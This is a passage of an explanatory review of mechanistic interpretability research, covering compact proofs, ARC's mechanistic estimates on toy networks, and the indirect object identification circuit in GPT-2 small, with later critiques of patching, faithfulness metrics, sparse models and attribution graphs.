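Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter way to compare explanations. The researcher uses an explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of its inputs right, then judges the proof by the accuracy it guarantees and by its length, meaning the computation needed to check it.

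Their networks output the largest of a few numbers. A network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Anybody can prove its exact accuracy by running all of them, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't require understanding how the network works. Suppose a researcher thinks that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The researcher can check the first claim on each of the 64 × 64 pairs of numbers and the second on each of the 64 numbers, then deduce what happens on all 16.8 million inputs. Wherever the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof must assume the worst case, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

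The team tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main difficulty was the many small errors with no visible pattern. A proof must allow for all of them pushing the network toward the wrong answer, and these allowances compound.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then applied compact proofs to networks trained on shuffles of five items. Using an explanation that drew on both earlier accounts, they proved that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate, and checking the proof took a third as long as trying every input. They could not prove any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. They also could not prove 95% accuracy for the remaining networks, so this toy problem is still only partly solved.

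### Mechanistic estimates and surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, uses best guesses in place of proofs. In January 2026 it released a collection of uninterpreted networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases for understanding models fully. ARC's *AlgZoo* argues that the field has put too little effort into completely understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding enormously complex ones.

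ARC defines an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning a prediction deduced from the weights. Researchers usually estimate performance by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and assuming it would perform similarly on inputs they haven't tried. A mechanistic estimate must not rely on that assumption for the whole network or any part of it.

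One ARC researcher illustrates the difference by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 do, sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimate might start by assuming that even and odd are equally likely, and that the result for one number is no evidence about any other. The 100 results then change the estimate only for those 100 numbers, so the overall estimate stays very close to 50%. If the assumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a reason that the estimator could take into account. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

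Such an estimate is attractive for alignment because it could in principle take account of misbehaviour that no tested input has triggered.

A mechanistic estimate can still be very bad. If a network chooses between ten positions, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways. The simpler grade compares the estimate's mean squared error with that of sampling when both use the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that, given suitable hints about a network's structure, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

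The harder grade is surprise accounting, which adds together two amounts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Surprise is measured in bits. Checking something that had a one-in-two chance of coming out that way adds 1 bit to the explanation's surprise, and a one-in-2,048 coincidence adds 11. The total also includes the surprise of whatever the estimate fails to predict. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is as small as the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Just listing the network's correct answers would give a high total, because each answer adds another coincidence.

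### A network with ten parameters

The simplest network that ARC describes in detail reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is just the smaller. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads its inputs one at a time and carries a hidden state, here two neurons, from each step to the next:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hi}x_0),\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_1 + W^{hi}x_1),\qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_2.$$

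ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the logits are the scores for the two positions. The three tables of weights contain 2, 4 and 4 numbers. ARC's analysis led to a version built by hand that never makes a mistake:

$$W^{hh}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=-W^{hh},\quad W^{hi}=\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

On the input (0.5, 2), the first step gives (0.5, −0.5), which ReLU turns into (0.5, 0). In the second step, $W^{hh}$ turns this into (−0.5, 0.5), and the new input adds (2, −2), for a total of (1.5, −1.5). After ReLU the hidden state is (1.5, 0), so the logits are (1.5, −1.5). The network correctly picks position 0, which holds the smaller number. Working through the other cases shows that the first logit always equals $x_1 - x_0$ and the second is its negative.

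The trained network is a slightly uneven copy of this one. ARC rescaled its neurons, which doesn't affect the outputs, until its input weights were also +1 and −1. The other eight weights then had the same signs as in the version built by hand, but different sizes. Because each ReLU either passes a number on or blocks it, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the second logit minus the first is

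$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,\qquad a_0,a_1>0.$$

$\Delta$ should be negative when $x_1$ is larger and positive when $x_0$ is larger. In four of the wedges, the sign of $\Delta$ follows from which coefficient is larger. In one of them, for example, both inputs are positive, $x_1$ is larger, and $a_0 < a_1$, so $\Delta$ must be negative. The other two wedges contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the right answer changes. The coefficients there have to be almost equal, and they are, to about one part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$).

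The network therefore goes wrong only in two thin slivers, between the line where the right answer changes and the line where its own answer does. A mismatch of 1 in 2,048 tilts one line away from the other by 1/4,096 of a radian. ARC tests the network on standard Gaussian inputs, which are spread evenly in all directions, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that the slivers take up:

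$$\frac{2\times 2^{-12}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. The deduction took a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

| What ARC had to check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 hidden-to-hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 bits |
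| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$ in each of 2 wedges | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The calculation is almost exact, so it leaves hardly any surprise. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to push those coefficients close to equality. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but for a network this small it is hard to think of anything the explanation leaves out.

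### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one, as ARC had done with the wedges, doesn't work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights. The next network ARC studied, which finds the second-largest of three numbers, has only four neurons and 32 parameters, but even there the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to avoid checking similar regions separately. Their estimates were roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, though they are less sure than they were about the previous one. They also used what they had learned to build a network by hand that was 99.99% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the original.

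The third network reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It is 95.3% accurate. ARC does not fully understand it, but after rescaling the neurons, the researchers decoded five of them.

| Neuron | Approximate content | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest input before the latest one | 6 |
| 4 | How much the latest input raised that maximum | 0 |
| 7 | Largest input so far, minus the latest | 6 − 3 = 3 |
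| 6 | The same, leaving out the last input but one | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the last input but two | 6 − 3 = 3 |

All the maxima count zero as one of the inputs. Neuron 6 is lower than neuron 7 because the number it leaves out, 6, was the largest. Comparing the two therefore shows where the largest number was and that the second-largest was 4. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that reaches 99%, but it needed 22 neurons, six more than the trained network has.

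So the researchers had found a good way to do the task, and some of the trained network's neurons seemed to use part of it. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that make them hard to interpret this way. The researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in their own version, and they had not worked out how much error their approximations would add to a calculation of the network's accuracy. They could not deduce its 95.3% accuracy, so the explanation is incomplete by their own standard. Many published circuits in language models would fail this standard much earlier.

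ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The method has to work on average across noisy versions of the weights, which rules out a lucky guess. ARC would regard success on most of the collection's larger models, including this one, as a major breakthrough.

Readers of *AlgZoo* soon went further than ARC had. One commented that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance in their activations, though only about 95% on some subsets. The commenter had not looked at ten of the other neurons, and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

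Another reader, Martin Keane, reported that the network became 100% accurate when he set every input except the two largest to zero. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Ablating almost any neuron did serious damage. He described a hidden state that moves along a spiral as the network reads, so that its angle records a position, with a smaller correction for which of the two largest numbers came first.

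Someone replied asking Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing from the weights the correlations he had observed. He made some progress. Once he knew which ReLUs were active at each step, he could collapse the later steps into a single linear operation and study that directly. But he wasn't sure he had done what was asked, and he did not produce an estimate of the accuracy. So even with this few parameters, an explanation can be quite detailed and still fall short of the test.

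### Newer results on random networks

ARC's next large result was about untrained networks. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the average output of random-weight MLPs without running them on any input (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

The method starts with a description of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the activations are distributed. For example, if the input to a neuron follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output after ReLU can be calculated without sampling: it is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. In a real network the distributions are not exactly bell curves, and the neurons are not independent. The algorithm therefore tracks quantities called cumulants. The first gives the means, the second the variances and covariances, and the higher ones the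 departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes more computation but gives a better estimate.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the new method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. At some points in that range, they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. They did especially well on rare events, which matter most for safety. Sampling with $N$ runs gives almost no information about an event much rarer than one in $N$. With a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ with an error under 30%.

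The figures count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because the team had not tried to optimise them for the hardware. A more serious limitation is that the algorithms depend on the weights being random. Training creates structure, and particular high-order cumulants that are negligible in a random network can become important. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to follow the structure as training adds it, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes matching sampling on several random mathematical problems, but those have no trained structure either.

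The ARC researcher who used the prime factors example writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of the structured kind. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's later reports show no sign of an estimate that meets the challenge for the 432-parameter network.

### Whether toy networks are a fair test

These cases show that a trained network can be understood. The error rate of the ten-parameter network follows from its weights, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The cases are much weaker evidence that similar methods will work on a language model, and the difference in size is only part of the reason.

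In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of challenges, people reverse-engineer networks that count the distinct symbols in a list of ten or find the largest of several numbers. These small tasks are unusual because they have short, exact solutions, which helps researchers recognise what a network has learned. Nobody could write down an exact solution for a task like composing a letter of condolence. ARC's estimates also require a mathematical description of the inputs, which is easy to give for Gaussian numbers, but nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot.

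Work on somewhat larger models also gives reason for caution. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers were excited to find apparently clean features in an artificially simple model with 512 neurons, but the same strategies failed on real language models. Researchers may be able to make language models easier to analyze by training them so that most weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace.

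But toy networks may also be misleadingly hard to understand. The 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons, whereas ARC needed 22 to build a legible version, and Keane found that nearly all of the 16 mattered. A network with neurons to spare might keep its functions more separate. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, has made a related argument about the early models from which the field drew its ideas. He thinks their neurons responded to unrelated things because of ordinary, mostly fixable problems, and that researchers wrongly blamed superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important but oversold, and notes that several interpretability researchers were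 much less impressed than outsiders. Even if the audit is right, knowing each neuron's main job would not be nearly enough to calculate how often the model will go wrong.

ARC responds to doubts about toy networks by arguing that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection. A full explanation of a language model would have to cover how it does these tasks, so anyone aiming for full understanding should be able to explain a network that does nothing else. This is a good argument against skipping the small cases, though solving them would not guarantee success with the large ones.

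In *Returning to ARC*, published in summer 2026, the organisation's new executive director describes its work as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely to succeed. The second is that finding the explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself, which he thinks is less than 50% likely to succeed. Mathematicians have managed this by hand for things they discovered by hand, and ARC hopes automated search can do it for networks produced by automated training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that they will know within six to twelve months.

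## Circuits found in language models and how they hold up when tested

Researchers trying to explain a language model trained on ordinary text usually start with one narrow behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it. The circuit they have studied most is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a flower to" with the indirect object, "John", so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

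*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed most of GPT-2 small's ability at this task to 26 attention heads. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 similar sentences. The gap between the two scores, or logit difference, averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

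### How GPT-2 small picks a name

A person could do this task by listing the names (John, Mary, Mary), crossing out the one that appears twice, and answering with the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found heads that carry out roughly these steps:

1. At "went", previous-token heads store the information that the word before was "Mary".
2. At the second "Mary", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Mary" and record its position. Induction heads, which usually continue repeated sequences, reach the same result by another route. They match the second "Mary" with the information stored at "went".
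3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" and bring this record to the end of the sentence. There it changes the queries of later heads, so that they attend less to "Mary". (The S stands for subject, the person who gives the flower.)
4. Also at "to", three name-mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to. Their queries now steer them away from "Mary", so they mostly copy "John".

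Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would help because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The last eight heads are backup name movers, which take over the copying if the regular name movers stop working.

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a technique they call path patching. For each head, they replaced what it sends directly to the output with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a flower to". Doing this to any one of three heads, which turned out to be the name movers, sharply reduced the logit difference. The team then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, and kept tracing back in this way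 towards the start of the sentence.

They also tested some of the heads separately. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on, they altered the information about where the repeated name first appeared. The logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore mostly pass on a position in the sentence, which nobody could have learned from the model's answers.

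### What the circuit leaves out

To test the circuit as a whole, the team replaced all attention-layer activations outside it with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but not which names appeared in it. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is the average when only the circuit $C$ is intact. If the circuit is faithful, $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's average logit difference.

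A circuit can be faithful and still miss half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. To detect this, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the results:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|.$$

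If $K$ is the circuit that the researcher found, the full model still works without it, but nothing is left of the explanation, so the difference is large. A complete circuit has a small difference for every possible $K$. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could only test some. The differences were small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads, but when the team searched for the worst subsets, they found some with a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the team couldn't say what they had in common.

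The circuit did better on minimality, the requirement that it contain nothing unnecessary. For each part, the team found some setting in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. But 1% is a low threshold, and some heads barely contribute.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but it was much easier to prove incomplete. Choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would therefore have meant picking the worse explanation.

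The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second mention of the right name, which the original analysis had not covered.

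The largest gap is the MLPs, which the team left running throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task. So the circuit describes how attention moves names and positions, but attention relies on other components that nobody had explained.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name. They guessed that dropout caused this. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* reports the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout.

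In 2024 two researchers measured how common this self-repair is on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, started with each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token, leaving aside its influence on later parts. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the score by that amount. They defined self-repair as the difference:

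$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

For example, if ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Removing a helpful head sometimes improved the model's performance.

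Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the correct token has a score of 10 and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one is 1.02, the score rises by 0.2, which hides a good part of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from a small set of neurons, different on each prompt, that normally cancel some of the head's output and have less to cancel when the head is gone.

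A low necessity score can mean that a head is unimportant, that it has a backup, or that ablating it rescaled everything else. Researchers can tell these apart by ablating parts together and holding the normalization divisor fixed, but this takes far more experiments than the usual method of ablating one part at a time.

### Scores that depend on the test

The 87% faithfulness score also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method. They then retested the IOI circuit with different choices of method.

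| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole parts | Much higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though not clearly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every word instead of only where the circuit says a head is inactive | Lower |
| Average over more sentences with three unrelated names | Higher |
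| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0% or above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does. The test that best matched Wang and colleagues' claims, with ablated connections and specified word positions, gave a median well above 100%.

The last row of the table matters because comparing averages and averaging percentages can give very different scores. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Comparing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On real sentences, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Even without these extremes, scores that were too high balanced scores that were too low, so the circuit matched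 the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation method partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One connection in it carried only information about word positions, which is the same in every input. The connection therefore seemed unnecessary when its activations were replaced with those from another input, but essential when they were set to zero, which destroyed the information. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this network, but all three scored perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the circuit that suited the kind of ablation each method used.

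The same applies to IOI. Sentences with three unrelated names also call for a name as the next word, so the averages still lead the model to output one. The circuit therefore only has to explain which name the model chooses, and the 87% measures only that. This criticism weakens the overall percentage more than it weakens the head-by-head evidence for what the name movers and S-inhibition heads do. The percentage means little without a full description of the test.

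### Patching a direction the model does not use

A single attention head or MLP may carry many features, so researchers often patch just one direction in its activations. They can find a suitable direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that patching it changes the model's output in the desired way. If patching a direction for a name's position makes the model answer as if the names had swapped places, this suggests that the model stores the position there but does not prove it.

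Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the network computes

$$h=(x,0,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

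A researcher can run the network on $x=1$ and patch in the activations from $x=5$, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for $x=1$ and (5, 0, 5) for $x=5$. Along this direction, the patch adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for $x=5$. But the patch produces this output by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second, without changing the third unit, which normally carries the input's value to the output.

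Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but had seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, where 100% means the lead disappears.

| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
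| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The direction DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that cannot influence the model on its own, as in the three-unit network. An MLP's hidden layer can contain many such components. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on the output. The residual-stream direction passed the corresponding test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and further experiments supported the claim that the name movers use it.

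Researchers disagree about whether this should be called an illusion. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), the researchers behind DAS replied that their directions still let people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence of DAS as a tool for steering, but not as a guide to how the model normally computes its answer.

A newer study suggests that the training objective can mislead researchers even where the direction is real. In the table, the learned direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the entire residual stream that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations of the two runs, and let $w$ measure how sensitive the output is to each activation. If perpendicular directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ together make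 up the whole space, then for small changes

$$w\cdot\Delta=\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)(d_i\cdot\Delta).$$

The left side is the effect of patching everything, and each term on the right is the effect of patching one direction. If patching one direction has three times the effect of patching everything, the other terms must add up to minus two times the effect of patching everything. DAS has then picked a direction whose effect the rest of the activations normally offset.

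Tanyel and Ayvaz found such a direction in a small model judging a film review. Patching it had three times the effect of patching the whole activation. When they trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation, instead of rewarding it for larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. This held for the final activations of fourteen models. In a published benchmark, they found that DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. They attribute its lead to this excess, although a larger effect had looked like evidence that a method had found the concept more precisely.

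### Many explanations for one network

Even without these errors, several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could, for example, check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so a network that does one is not doing the other.

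The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical step such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started with just two algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

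As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions reduced it little further. Selecting only the smallest circuits still left more than one candidate.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for language models in one respect. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so the data can rule out relatively few explanations. A language model's behaviour on varied text can rule out many more. But a language model also has vastly more parts from which to build alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and argue that anyone who thinks the problem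 goes away at scale needs to show why.

Having several explanations is harmless for some purposes, since an engineer can use any of them if they all predict what the model will do and how it will respond to changes. It becomes a problem when the explanations agree on the tested inputs but disagree on others, which is the case that matters for safety.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Anyone who claims that a network runs a certain algorithm has to say which activations correspond to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by rotating the space of activations and assigning some of the new coordinates to each variable. Researchers then swap those coordinates between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The success rate is called interchange intervention accuracy.

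A rotation is a linear map, but the theory of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, they can match almost any network perfectly to any algorithm for a task the network solves. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in each layer and that suitable activations can produce any output.

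For example, a map could work like a lookup table. It could identify the input from the activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and select activations that make the network give that answer. The match would be perfect, but the map would have done the whole task instead of the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice too. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm for IOI that first determines the order in which the names appear. With complex maps, they matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. They measured accuracy on examples they had not used to fit the maps, so the maps weren't just memorising answers. However, on a simpler task, one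 of three algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy with every map they tried, which they attributed to the maps being too small.

If the map is restricted to a rotation, the claim can fail for a random network and hold for a trained one, so it is again informative about what training produced. With rotations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it improved during training roughly as the model got better at IOI.

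This solution assumes that models store the relevant information linearly, which is not true of every concept. If a model stores a variable in some other way, a rotation may miss an algorithm that the model implements, and a more flexible map may find one that it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. A linear map doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. The misleading direction in GPT-2 small's MLP and the directions with inflated effects were all linear.

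### Models trained to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao's team at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to interpret by training transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero. Each neuron or attention channel in these models therefore has few connections.

For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with a similar ability to predict text. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by allowing it more connections. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

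In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these results with the IOI circuit, which consists of more than two dozen whole attention heads with 64 channels each and leaves the MLPs unexplained. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. The team also ablates by replacing activations with averages over general training text. Unlike averages over the sentences with three names, these contain no hints about the task, so the circuit has to compute more of the behaviour itself.

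Weight-sparse models retain only some of the ability to model language, and Gao accepts that the approach cannot itself scale to frontier models. He thinks better metrics could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, a model older and weaker than GPT-2 small. He also writes that neurons or connections picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated.

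A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time in two sparse models, one trained on code and the other on simple stories. The same was not true of dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share of interpretable weights look larger. Since one weight can play different roles in several circuits, explaining each weight separately doesn't explain how they work together.

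The team built new models instead of explaining existing ones. Its circuits show how a transformer can do a task, but a dense model may do it differently. Gao concedes that this makes the comparison with IOI harder, though he guesses that the methods will extend to existing models. His team has started on this with "bridges", linear maps that convert between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that text prediction still works when some layers come from one model and some from the other.

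If bridges work well, they connect the two models at many points, which is stronger evidence that the models work alike than matching outputs. But two layers can produce the same outputs from the same inputs in different ways, so even a good bridge wouldn't prove that the dense layer works like the sparse one. Gao suggests applying bridges to a narrow part of a model's behaviour, which seems more realistic than building a sparse version of the whole model.

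### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's approach leaves the original model unchanged and builds a more readable substitute for parts of it. The main tool is the transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to take the same input as an MLP and produce nearly the same output using a few active features. Researchers substitute transcoders for the model's MLPs and call the result a replacement model.

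Transcoders make mistakes that add up over many layers. For any one prompt, researchers can correct these by adding an error term, the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting local replacement model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error term would make even a transcoder that produced nonsense match perfectly.

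The next step is to trace how the features affect one another. Researchers fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at the values they had on the prompt. Apart from the features themselves switching on or off, everything is now linear, so the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the influence of a source $s$ on a target $t$ as

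$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The influences on a feature add up exactly to its input.

For the earlier prompt about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the total input to a feature for France might be 6 (the numbers here are invented), with 4 coming from a feature for the Eiffel Tower, 0.5 from the word "country" and 1.5 from error terms. The France feature would then raise the score for "euro". An attribution graph shows all such influences. To keep the graph manageable, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces at most the 7,500 most influential features for a prompt and then prunes the weaker connections. In the vision-language study, which extended the method to a model that also processes images, human experts worked out the final circuit from the graph, so the finished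 diagram depends on their judgement about what to keep and how to label it.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it in that model, for example by replacing "France" with "China".

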